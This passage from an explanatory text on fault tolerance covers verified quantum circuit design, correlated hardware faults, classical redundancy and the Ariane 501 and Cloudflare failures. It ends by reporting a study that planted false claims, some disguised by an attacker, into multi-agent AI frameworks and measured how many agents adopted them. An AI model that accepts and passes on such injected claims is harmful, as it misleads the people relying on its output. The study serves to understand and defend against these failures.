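A claim can also be weak because it guarantees only that dangerous faults are detected. Paz and colleagues note that fault tolerance has no standard definition, and adopt one in which the circuit may raise a flag, abort and start again. This works well for preparing a known state, where aborting loses only time, but badly for a gate in the middle of a long computation, where aborting throws away everything done so far. If each gadget aborts with probability one per cent, only about seven runs in a thousand get through 500 gadgets.

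The definition that Paz and colleagues use also sets a looser limit on errors, allowing one undetected fault to leave up to t errors. For a distance-three code, that is the usual one error. For a distance-five code it is two, so a second fault elsewhere can bring the total to three, which the code cannot correct. A circuit can therefore satisfy the definition while its logical error rate falls only as p², although a strict distance-five design would achieve p³. A sound definition for larger codes must limit the errors left by every number of faults up to t.

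### Trying every fault by computer

*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026) describes a verifier that applies the stricter rule. It first checks that the fault-free circuit works correctly for every combination of random measurement results. It then inserts each possible fault after a gate, on an incoming qubit or in a measurement result, traces its effect to the end of the circuit, and records the error left in the data and which flags changed.

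To study several faults at once, the program combines the recorded errors and flags instead of running the circuit again. This shortcut matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. One of the distance-five circuits has 78 two-qubit gates, which form 3,003 pairs. With 15 possible errors at each gate, two gate faults can happen in about 676,000 ways.

For every i up to t, any i faults must either change a flag or leave an error of weight at most i. The program measures an error's weight as the smallest weight among all errors that act identically on the encoded data. If it just counted the qubits an error touches, it would reject a circuit for leaving Z4 Z5 Z6 Z7, which is check A itself and has no effect on the encoded data.

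Lahiri and Marquardt sort the results differently for different tasks. When the circuit prepares a known state, the worst outcome is a silent event, in which too large an error remains but no flag changes. If a flag does change, the computer can discard the state. For a gate, the program checks whether the next round of correction could repair the damage. It groups all events that give the same flags and the same syndrome. If one repair fixes every event in a group, nothing needs to be discarded, but no single repair can fix two events that differ by a logical error.

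This kind of rule can reject circuits that work. The standard way to prepare a surface-code state orders the gates so that hook errors run across the direction of a logical error. The verifier still finds 16 silent single faults in it at distance three, 64 at distance five and 256 at distance nine. Lahiri and Marquardt point out that a decoder that accounts for these hooks could correct them in the next round. Their own circuits eliminate silent events by measuring additional checks, but at distance five they use 78 two-qubit gates instead of 40. A failed test is therefore a reason to look at the decoder before rejecting a circuit.

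Passing a check of up to t faults establishes how steeply the logical error rate falls with the physical error rate, but not how large it is. Its size depends on the number of fatal sets of t + 1 faults, which is the malignant-pair count when t = 1. The verifier ignores idle qubits because every fault on a waiting qubit has the same effect as a fault already on the list. This omission does not affect the slope, but waiting still adds places where faults can occur. Lahiri and Marquardt therefore make short circuits a secondary goal of their search, but they do not report a count of malignant pairs.

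The check can also reveal a limit that applies to every circuit. Suppose a circuit enlarges a surface-code block from distance three to distance five without discarding any runs. Three faults on the incoming qubits can form an undetectable logical error of the small code. One of those faults alone then gives the same syndrome and flags as the other two together, but needs a different repair. The larger code should correct both cases, but the syndrome and flags cannot distinguish them. Lahiri and Marquardt conclude that enlarging a code is fault-tolerant, by the standard of the larger code, only if the computer may discard some runs.

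### Language models that search with a verifier

With an automatic test, researchers can let a language model propose circuits without trusting its reasoning. Two studies from 2026 had very different success with this approach.

Paz and colleagues gave three models a circuit that was not fault-tolerant and asked them to add flag qubits. The models could call a checking tool up to 15 times, and the codes had between four and 196 qubits. A model scored points for a code if its circuit kept the encoded state correct and caught a larger share of dangerous faults than the original. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 2,830 points out of 16,340, while GPT-5.2 scored 2,220 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 276 under the same settings. Because partial improvement earned points, these scores overstate how close the models came to fault tolerance. In that setting Claude produced 152 circuits that flagged at least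 some dangerous faults, but on average they flagged only 12 per cent of them. As with weight 1.6 in the table above, a circuit that misses most of its dangerous faults still fails at a rate proportional to p.

Lahiri and Marquardt used later models, mainly GPT-6.1-sol, inside an evolutionary search. The model writes a short program that builds a circuit, the verifier scores the circuit, and the best programs and the model's notes go into the next prompt. The model can also run the verifier on several candidates before submitting one. For the surface code, the first generation produced preparation circuits without silent events at distances three, five, seven and nine. For the colour code, a relative of Steane's code, the same result at distance nine took 11 generations.

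The search also improved on circuits designed by people. For a CNOT between two blocks of the five-qubit code, which has no transversal version, it found a circuit with 29 two-qubit gates and 16 time steps, compared with 65 gates and 84 steps for the earlier design that passes the same test. For the Hadamard gate on the 15-qubit code, it found a circuit with 46 two-qubit gates and two ancillas, whereas Anker and Marvian's flagged version has 8,634 gates and 68 ancillas. The Hadamard comparison favours the search, because the search's count leaves out the round of correction that must follow and use the flags.

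The surface code has no transversal S gate, and the search was for an S gate circuit that used only a block's own qubits and ancillas. It succeeded at distance three, but after 60 generations at distance five, some faults still led to groups that no single repair could fix. When the model could also use extra qubits around the block, it found a solution at both distances. The failure at distance five does not prove that no compact circuit exists.

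The two studies differ in their models, codes, tasks and time limits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. The quality of the feedback plausibly contributed. Paz and colleagues returned a single score for fault tolerance, while Lahiri and Marquardt listed the events that a circuit failed to correct.

In either approach, the claim is only as reliable as the verifier. A search that runs until the verifier reports no failures can easily produce a circuit vulnerable to any type of fault the verifier doesn't check, such as the two-qubit errors that caused the seven-qubit circuit of Li and colleagues to fail. It is therefore worth testing a finished circuit with separate software that simulates random faults and measures the slope of the logical error rate.

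### Paired tests on hardware

Simulations and enumerations assume a list of faults, but a real machine may have faults that aren't on it. The most direct test is to run a fault-tolerant circuit and an ordinary one on the same machine, with the same task and code. *Fault-Tolerant Operation of a Quantum Error-Correction Code* (2020) reports this comparison on the nine-qubit Bacon-Shor code for preparing an encoded state, applying an encoded gate and measuring the checks. In each case, the fault-tolerant version suppressed errors more than the ordinary one.

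The code makes the comparison practical because its fault-tolerant circuits need few extra parts. Its nine qubits form a square, numbered 1 to 9 row by row. In the encoded 0, the three columns are not entangled with each other, so a fault while preparing one cannot reach the other two. Within a column, two bit flips cancel and two phase flips are equivalent to one on the third qubit, so the fault leaves at most one bit flip and one phase flip. The result needs no testing, and the preparation never has to be restarted.

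Measuring the checks also takes few extra qubits. Each check covers six qubits, but a single ancilla is enough, whereas in Steane's code it was unsafe even for a check on four. The Bacon-Shor code has extra freedom that makes some double errors harmless, including a pair of phase flips in the same row. For example, the check on the first two columns covers qubits 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the ancilla interacts with them in that order, a phase flip on it halfway through leaves the error Z5 Z7 Z8 on the data. Qubits 7 and 8 are in the same row, so their phase flips are harmless and only the error on qubit 5 remains.

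If the ancilla instead interacts with the qubits down the first column and then the second, the same fault leaves the error Z2 Z5 Z8, a logical phase flip that no check detects. Both circuits use one ancilla and six gates, so here a good gate order contains the fault without extra ancillas or gates.

In other cases, containing faults takes many extra gates, which can do more harm than the faults they guard against. *Direct measurement of Bacon-Shor code stabilizers* (2018) shows this in a simulation of a trapped-ion machine, comparing a 13-qubit version of the Bacon-Shor code with Surface-17, a 17-qubit version of the surface code. Both codes have distance three. Each simulated run encodes a state, corrects errors once and measures the data. Surface-17 can correct more errors, but preparing its encoded state takes many more operations. The Bacon-Shor version had the lower logical error rate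 for every source and strength of noise in the simulation. In a longer computation with more rounds of correction, preparation would make up a smaller share of the operations, so this result does not settle which code is better for longer computations.

As a rough rule, if an ordinary circuit fails with probability c × p and its fault-tolerant replacement fails with probability A × p², the replacement's extra gates reduce failures only when the fault rate p is below c/A. For example, suppose an ordinary preparation circuit has four locations where a single fault is fatal (c = 4), and its replacement has 40 locations. Those 40 locations form 780 pairs, and if a quarter of the pairs are malignant, as in the grid layout above, A is 195. The replacement is then more reliable at any fault rate below about two per cent, and at p = 1/1,000 it fails about 20 times less often.

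For a large gadget, the break-even fault rate can be well below the fault rates of present machines. With c = 1.6 and A = 76,948, it is about two in 100,000. This figure overstates the problem, because A comes from a worst-case count and pairs of faults would also affect the ordinary circuit. Even so, a fault-tolerant circuit can fail more often than an ordinary one on today's hardware and still be the better design for a machine with lower fault rates.

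Repeating a paired test with added noise can distinguish a circuit that contains its faults from one that merely has fewer gates, which a test at a single noise level cannot do. This works because the repeated test is the slope test described earlier for simulations, run on the machine itself.

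## Faults that strike many components at once

A fault-tolerant gadget limits the damage from one fault, and counting the fatal pairs of faults then shows that failures are rare because a second fault is rare. Even if every gadget works as designed, this argument does not hold for common-cause faults, where one event or shared defect makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

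The encoded gate with 100 locations from the first section fails with probability at most 4,950p² if faults are independent. Suppose that a power surge also ruins the whole block once in every million gates, whatever the value of p. Independent faults contribute at most 0.5 failures per million gates at p = 1/100,000, and at most 0.005 at p = 1/1,000,000. Better gates and larger codes reduce only this independent part, so the total failure rate can't fall below the one failure per million gates that the surge causes.

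### Which correlations the threshold proofs allow

Many threshold proofs, including the proof by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, permit correlated faults, provided that the probability of faults hitting all s locations in any given set is at most p^s. Suppose two neighbouring qubits fail together once in a million steps. The condition holds for that pair if p is at least 1/1,000, so a designer can allow for the correlation by assuming a higher fault rate.

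The same method fails for an event that hits a whole block. A distance-seven surface code has 49 data qubits. If an event damages all of them once in ten billion cycles, the condition requires p⁴⁹ to be at least one in ten billion, so p must be at least about 0.62. No code has a threshold that high, so the proof gives no guarantee, even though the event is extremely rare. Aliferis and colleagues state that most fault-tolerant designs assume that errors damaging many qubits at once are rare. Their proof also covers some noise correlated in space and time.

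Qubits can also disturb one another continuously through weak interactions that nobody can switch off. The threshold theorem in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* allows such an interaction between every pair of qubits if it weakens quickly enough with distance and is weak enough overall. On a flat chip, the number of qubits at distance r from a given qubit grows in proportion to r. The total disturbance on one qubit therefore stays finite however large the chip becomes if the interaction falls as 1/r³, but keeps growing with the chip if it falls as 1/r².

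*Hamiltonian Formulation of Quantum Error Correction and Correlated Noise* (Novais and Mucciolo, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion for qubits that share a noisy environment. The noise behaves in the long run like the random faults of the standard proof if its correlations decay fast enough. If they decay slowly, that proof no longer holds, but error correction may still help. *Limitations in quantum computing from resource constraints* (2020) finds that it has some use even against noise that is too long-ranged for a threshold.

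### Bursts from cosmic rays

A high-energy particle hitting the chip is a common-cause fault for superconducting qubits. The impact releases vibrations that spread through the material and break up the paired electrons that carry current without resistance. The fragments, called quasiparticles, can tunnel through the Josephson junction, the thin barrier in each qubit, and absorb the qubit's energy, making a qubit in |1⟩ fall to |0⟩.

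McEwen, Faoro and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving catastrophic error bursts from cosmic rays in large arrays*, observed error bursts on 26 qubits of a Google processor. Every 100 microseconds, they set all the qubits to |1⟩, waited a microsecond and measured them. About four qubits normally gave the wrong result. In one burst the number jumped to about 24, and the burst took around 25 milliseconds to die away, long enough for some 25,000 cycles of error correction. Bursts came every ten seconds on average. Measurements at finer time resolution showed that the errors began in one spot and spread across the chip within about a millisecond.

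Two experiments tied such bursts to cosmic rays by placing particle detectors near the chip. In *Direct evidence for cosmic-ray-induced correlated errors in superconducting qubit array* (2024), two detectors directly beneath the sample box registered the muons that triggered correlated errors. *Synchronous Detection of Cosmic Rays and Correlated Errors in Superconducting Qubit Arrays* (2024) describes a similar timing experiment and concludes that the qubits must resist radiation because shielding them from cosmic rays is difficult.

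The main way to do this is gap engineering, in which the manufacturer gives the superconductors on the two sides of the junction different energy gaps. The difference creates a barrier that slow quasiparticles cannot cross. Pinckney and McJunkin (2026), in *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies*, fired electrons from an accelerator at several designs and found that a greater gap difference made correlated energy losses less severe. Gap engineering may also help against vibrations from the refrigerator's mechanical cooler, another common cause of correlated errors. *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits* (2026) reports that two gap-engineered devices showed neither radiation bursts nor refrigerator bursts, but refrigerator bursts vary over time, so their absence may have been a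 coincidence.

### The floor in Google's repetition codes

A long repetition code is useful for finding rare correlated errors. It protects against only one type of error, but it reaches a large distance with few qubits, so independent errors almost never make it fail and the remaining failures have other causes.

*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports a Google experiment in which a distance-25 repetition code had a logical error rate of 1.7 per million cycles. A single high-energy event caused most of these errors, and the rate was about ten times lower without the 0.15 per cent of runs it affected.

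In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) repeated the test on a 72-qubit chip with gap-engineered junctions. They ran a distance-29 code for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours of processor time, and used the same data to get results for smaller distances. Between distances five and 11, each increase of two divided the logical error rate by 8.4. If that trend had continued from distance 15 to distance 29, the rate would have fallen by a further factor of about three million, but it levelled off at about one in ten billion.

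Six large bursts caused the failures at the highest distances. Each struck a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits and faded with a time constant of about 0.4 milliseconds. Six bursts in 20 billion cycles is a rate of about three per ten billion cycles, which is close to the error floor. One would expect this if a large burst can ruin the data whatever the size of the code. The code did not fail at distance 29, but the Google team attribute this to lucky decoding after the worst bursts. The team did not know what caused the bursts.

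Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues offered an explanation in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (2025). The barrier stops quasiparticles from crossing the junction, but quasiparticles near the junction still weaken the current through it, which lowers the qubit's frequency by up to 3 MHz for about a millisecond. A 1 MHz shift puts a qubit's phase off by a full turn in a microsecond, roughly the length of one correction cycle. The impact therefore causes phase errors on many qubits at once.

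To test the connection, the team ran a repetition code on part of the chip and monitored the qubits beside it. They recorded 105 bursts in eight hours. The code's false check results lasted about a millisecond, as long as the neighbouring qubits' phase errors, whereas the neighbours' energy loss lasted ten microseconds. The team call the phase errors a plausible explanation for the floor.

The frequency shift changes slowly, so a pulse that reverses the qubit halfway through a waiting period makes the unwanted phase from the second half cancel that from the first. Kurilovich and colleagues added such pulses to their circuit and deliberately shifted every qubit's frequency by 2 MHz. The proportion of checks that changed between cycles rose by about 5 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in the original circuit. With the pulses, real impacts disturbed the code for only about ten microseconds.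 Kurilovich and colleagues caution that the method may not carry over directly to other codes, and suggest adding traps to the chip to absorb quasiparticles and vibrations.

| Experiment | Protection | Interval between bursts | Qubits affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEwen and colleagues, 26 qubits | None | About 10 seconds | Up to all 26 | About 25 milliseconds |
| Google's distance-29 repetition code | Gap engineering | About one hour (large bursts only) | About 30 | About 0.4 milliseconds |
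| Kurilovich and colleagues, 60 qubits | Gap engineering | 71 seconds, or 22 minutes for bursts that hit over half the qubits | Median of 15 | About 1 millisecond, or 10 microseconds with extra pulses |

The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) still gives the floor as one in ten billion. The floor has fallen by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2022, mainly because of hardware changes rather than the small increase in code distance. But a computation of several hours would still encounter several large bursts.

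Whether a larger code can survive a burst depends partly on how long the burst lasts. *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (Tan, Pattison and colleagues, 2024) simulated bursts that raise the error rate across the whole block for a single cycle. For some combinations of burst and background error rates, a large enough surface code could store data for as long as desired. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) used a different model of rare events that raise the error rate of a whole block. In that model, the repetition code kept a threshold but failed much more often. The toric code, a close relative of the surface code, lost its threshold once the error rate during an event exceeded the normal threshold. Repetition-code experiments can therefore detect bursts, but they cannot show that a surface code would survive them.

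Qian Xu and colleagues proposed in 2022 to limit the damage from an impact by spreading each encoded qubit over several chips, so that the code could repair the loss of one chip. They estimated that this would reduce the rate of logical errors caused by such impacts from one every ten seconds to less than one a month.

### Leakage

A physical qubit usually has more than two energy levels, and a fault can push it into a level that represents neither 0 nor 1, which is called leakage. As *Measuring and Suppressing Quantum State Leakage in a Superconducting Qubit* (2015) explains, a leaked qubit has a randomizing effect on the qubits it interacts with and can stay leaked for several cycles. One fault then causes errors in neighbouring qubits over successive cycles, even though each gate acts on only two qubits.

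The remedy is to force qubits back into their two proper levels in every cycle. When the Google team did this in 2024, it made little difference at distance three, but at distance five it raised the error suppression factor by 35 per cent. The number of checks that detected an error fell by only 12 per cent, so these errors did disproportionate harm. The team estimated that leakage and stray interactions between qubits made up about 17 per cent of the causes of logical error, and expected that share to grow as ordinary gate errors became rarer. Xin, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *Improved error correction with leakage reduction units built into qubit measurement*, removed 98.4 per cent of the leakage during the measurement itself, without taking extra time.

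### Why von Neumann scrambled the wires

Designers of classical computers dealt with correlated errors decades before quantum computing. In a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, John von Neumann described a method he called multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of wires meant to carry the same bit. After each logic operation, a restoring stage takes three wires at a time from the bundle and outputs their majority value, which reduces the number of wires with the wrong bit.

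Suppose a bundle of 3,000 wires has 300 wrong ones at random positions. A majority gate gives the wrong output if at least two of its three inputs are wrong. This happens with a probability of about 2.8 per cent, so about 84 wires are wrong after one stage. Now suppose that wires 1, 2 and 3 always feed gates 1, 2 and 3, wires 4, 5 and 6 always feed gates 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The three gates in each group have the same inputs, so wrong outputs come in groups of three. Each group feeds the same three gates at the next stage, so these errors survive however many stages follow.

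Von Neumann therefore sent the wires through a random permutation before each restoring stage. The three wires in a bad group then usually go to different gates, where correct wires outvote them. The second stage leaves about seven wrong wires, and the third almost certainly leaves none. If the gates also fail, new errors keep appearing, but the stages keep them few as long as the gates are reliable enough.

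Scrambling breaks up correlations among a minority of wrong wires, but it doesn't help when a common cause, such as a wrong value at the input, puts the same error on the whole bundle.

### A single voter and three voters

Triple redundancy applies the same idea to larger parts. Three copies of a module compute the same result, and a voter passes on the majority result. If each copy fails independently with probability 1/1,000, the probability that two or more fail together is about three in a million. But if the single voter fails with probability 1/10,000, or 100 in a million, it accounts for about 97 per cent of all failures.

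Three voters solve this problem within a chain of modules. Each voter receives the outputs of all three copies but feeds only one copy of the next module. If a voter fails, only that copy gets a bad input, and the next vote corrects the error. A voter and the module it feeds form a lane, which fails with probability about 0.0011. Two lanes therefore fail together about 3.6 times per million, and a design with one voter fails 28 times as often. As with a transversal gate, a single fault leaves at most one error in each group of three. Something must still combine the three results at the end of the chain, and designers often use a simple physical part for this, such as an actuator pushed by three motors.

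These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If 1 per cent of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all three, that adds ten failures per million, almost three times the number from independent faults. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta, and in highly redundant systems it often matters more than the failure rate of individual parts.

### Fault containment regions

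In the 1970s, engineers of flight computers tried to build independence into the hardware. NASA supported two designs, both published in 1978, with a target of about one failure in a billion hours. SIFT, developed at SRI International, ran each critical task on several processors and voted on the results in software. Each processor could read the others' memory but write only to its own, so a faulty one couldn't overwrite good data elsewhere. FTMP, developed at the Draper Laboratory, grouped processors and memories in threes, ran them in step and voted in hardware each time they exchanged data.

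In 1994, Jaynarayan Lala and Richard Harper set out the general principle of the fault containment region, a group of components that keeps working correctly whatever logical or electrical fault occurs outside it. Each region therefore needs its own power supply and clock, electrical isolation on every connection to other regions, and enough physical distance that damage to one region does not reach another.

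Even with perfect isolation, three regions are not always enough. In research for SIFT, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport considered a faulty unit that sends different values to different receivers. Suppose unit A sends 1 to B and 0 to C, and B and C then exchange the values they received. C reports 0, but B can't tell whether A sent two different values or C misreported its value. With a fourth unit, the three receivers exchange what they received and take the majority, so a single faulty unit cannot make the others disagree. In general, preventing this disagreement when f regions are faulty takes at least 3f + 1 regions.

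Hermann Kopetz, who developed the time-triggered architecture, a design for safety-critical networks, distinguished between containing a fault and containing the error it causes. Walls, separate power supplies and isolated wiring keep a fault inside its region. But the region still sends messages, and a message with a wrong value carries the error to other regions, where healthy hardware uses it to compute a wrong result.

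Kopetz concluded that containing errors takes at least two regions, because a faulty unit cannot be trusted to check its own messages. Timing errors and wrong values also need separate treatment. A guardian outside the unit can block messages sent at the wrong moment, including a flood that would stop other units from communicating. To catch a wrong value in a message that arrives on time, the receiver needs something to compare it with, such as the results of two other units that did the same work.

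### When the repair itself spreads

If a wrong message has already reached other units, the repair can spread to them too. Brian Randell called this the domino effect in a 1975 paper on software that tolerates its own design errors. In his design, programs save their state from time to time and return to the last saved state after detecting an error. If programs exchange messages but choose independently when to save, one program's return to an earlier state can force others to go back as well.

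Suppose A and B both start at 10:00. A saves its state at 10:20 and 10:40, and B saves its state at 10:10 and 10:30. They take turns sending each other a message every ten minutes, starting with A at 10:05. At 10:50, A detects an error.

1. A returns to 10:40. This cancels its message of 10:45, which B has already used, so B returns to 10:30.
2. This cancels B's message of 10:35, which is part of A's saved state, so A returns to 10:20.
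3. This cancels A's message of 10:25, so B returns to 10:10.
4. This cancels B's message of 10:15, so A returns to its start at 10:00.
5. This cancels A's message of 10:05, so B also returns to its start.

Both programs lose all their work, although each saved its state every 20 minutes and the error may have been only minutes old. Randell's remedy was what he called a conversation. All the programs in a group save their states before exchanging any messages, send nothing outside the group, and leave together only when every one has passed a test of its results. If one fails, the whole group returns to the start of the conversation and no further. The drawback is that fast programs have to wait for slow ones. No scheme of this kind can reverse an action in the outside world, such as opening a valve, so the test has to come before the action.

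### Independent programs that fail together

Physical separation does not protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. One response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and a voter chooses the majority answer. Its benefit depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on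 two inputs eight of them did. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, about 126 inputs would have caused joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. Across all 2,925 ways of choosing three programs, two or more of the three failed on about 37 inputs per million, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about one input per million, a 650-fold improvement.

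Algirdas Avižienis, who pioneered N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment did not follow the method's strict development process. They argued that better specifications and tighter rules for keeping teams apart would have prevented many of the shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence and had never claimed that several versions bring no benefit. Their data did show a valuable 19-fold gain. But a designer who multiplies the failure rates of separately written programs will greatly overestimate their combined reliability unless there is evidence that those particular programs fail independently.

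Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together in this way even if the teams don't copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that every program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and that none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the rate of one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that teams made to use different methods might find different inputs hard, which could make joint failures rarer than independence predicts. Systems that run several copies of the same language model, covered in a later section, have much less diversity than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students.

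### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number in both units that was too large for its format.

The software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, whose early flight path kept the number small, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. When the conversion failed in the active unit, the software shut the unit down, as designed. The standby unit had failed for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier, so the main computer could not switch to it.

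The shutdown also caused the kind of error that Kopetz described. The active unit had detected its own fault and stopped, but it put a diagnostic pattern on the data line, and the main computer used it as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned too sharply, and the forces tore the boosters away.

The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off. It belonged to a routine that aligns the unit on the launch pad, and it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this failure. To save processor time, they protected only four, believing the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification. A second program written independently from the same specification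 might therefore have contained the same assumption.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticized a culture that considered only random hardware failures, for which it makes sense to shut down the failed unit and switch to a backup. It recommended running only the software needed in flight, testing the complete system with real equipment and realistic flight data, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. It also argued that software "should be assumed to be faulty" until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

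### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025, many of them showed error pages for about three hours. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a configuration file for the system that detects automated traffic, and the network copied that file to all its machines every few minutes.

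The software on those machines reserved memory for at most 200 entries in the file, although it normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, and the program that handles traffic crashed because it had no code to handle that case. The machines were separate, but they all received the same file and had the same limit.

Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of the traffic program to a new one, and the file affected both. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as automated, so customers who blocked automated traffic also turned away real visitors. The old version's failure was less visible because its machines appeared healthy.

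The fault was hard to find because it was intermittent. Engineers were updating the database in stages, and the query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one if it ran on an old part. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 UTC, put an earlier file in place, and restored most traffic by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

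Cloudflare updated the database in stages but sent the resulting file to the whole network at once, because attackers change their methods quickly. Checking the file on a few machines before releasing it to the rest would probably have exposed the crash, though it would have delayed the release. Cloudflare's announced remedies include checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, adding more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network, and reviewing how each part of the traffic program handles errors.

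## Errors passed between AI agents in messages and shared context

Cloudflare's machines failed together because they all read the same bad file. A group of AI agents can fail in a similar way because much of the text they work from comes from other agents.

Before each step, an agent reads its context, which may contain standing instructions, the task, documents and messages from other agents. It then writes an answer or calls a tool. Some groups have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among subagents and merges their results. In other groups, the agents take turns writing in a shared chat.

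Each agent with its context is a component, a mistake by one agent is a fault, and the false claim it leaves in the text is an error. Messages carry errors between components, as two-qubit gates do. Suppose a planning agent writes that a program needs version 2 of a software library when it needs version 1. The coding agent writes code for version 2, the testing agent installs version 2, and the reviewer finds that the plan, code and tests agree. One fault has affected the work of four agents, and comparing their outputs cannot reveal it. The same thing happened in the three-bit circuit when a fault struck before either copy was made and produced 111.

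An agent, unlike a qubit, can reject what it receives. But ordinary text has no codewords or parity checks, so a designer cannot list every fault and prove that a group of agents will stop it from spreading. The evidence on how errors spread comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many agents adopt them.

### One planted claim in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single claim through six software frameworks for building groups of agents. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work and measured the share of agents that adopted it, meaning that their output stated the claim or relied on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it did not count.

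| Framework | Layout | Agents | Average share that adopted the claim by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Group chat | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Group chat | 3 | 100% |

In a chain, the claim spread one agent at a time. In a star, where one central agent talks to all the others, the share of agents that accepted the claim jumped as soon as the central agent did. In the group chats, almost every agent had accepted it within three steps. Reviewer agents did not reliably stop it.

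These groups were small, and the claim started in the instructions, which developers train models to follow. An agent with no outside information also had little reason to doubt it. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim through ordinary inputs and messages and checked only whether it reached the final output. Plainly worded claims rarely did, except in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where they reached it in 46.7 per cent of runs. Claims an attacker had disguised as legitimate reached the final output in most runs in every framework except CrewAI. So agents do not pass on everything they read, and how authoritative a claim seems matters a great deal.

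Xie and colleagues also argue that a claim becomes harder to remove over time because later work builds on it. On average, a correction at step 2 came after one round of affected text, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. These counts measure how much text a correction has to override, but not how often it succeeds.

### Where the claim starts

In a star, the central agent is the hub and the others are workers, or leaves, which usually exchange messages only with the hub. Xie and colleagues planted the claim in either the hub or a worker. In LangGraph, the claim affected 100 per cent of the group when planted in the hub and 9.7 per cent when planted in a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent.

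If these figures are shares of four agents, one affected worker counts as 25 per cent, so an average of 9.7 per cent means that in many runs not even one worker adopted the claim. One possible reason is that LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next, and a worker it never calls cannot pass anything on.

A worker's claim reaches the other workers only if the hub repeats it, so the hub can stop a worker's errors from spreading. But every worker reads what the hub writes, so the hub's own errors can reach the whole group unchecked. The single ancilla that touches four data qubits has the same problem, as does the single voter in triple redundancy.

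### An equation for the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those used for epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. An agent that lacks it adopts it with probability β, the adoption rate, from each agent that it reads and that holds the claim. This gives

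s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The bracket is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. If β is 0.37 and two of them certainly hold the claim, the bracket is 1 − 0.63², or about 0.60. Hearing a claim from two agents is more persuasive than hearing it from one, even if both got it from the same source.

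While few agents hold the claim, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the s_j. Each round then multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix and A is the message graph written as a table, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the share of affected agents eventually grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ per round. The claim therefore spreads if

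βλ > δ

and dies out if βλ is smaller than δ.

### A fully linked group of five

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting the outputs that contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. In the fully linked group, where every agent reads the other four, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The largest eigenvalue λ of such a group equals the number of agents each one reads, here 4, so βλ is 1.48, about 59 times the recovery rate δ.

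If one agent holds the claim at the start, the equation gives these shares:

| Round | Average probability that an agent holds the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 96% |

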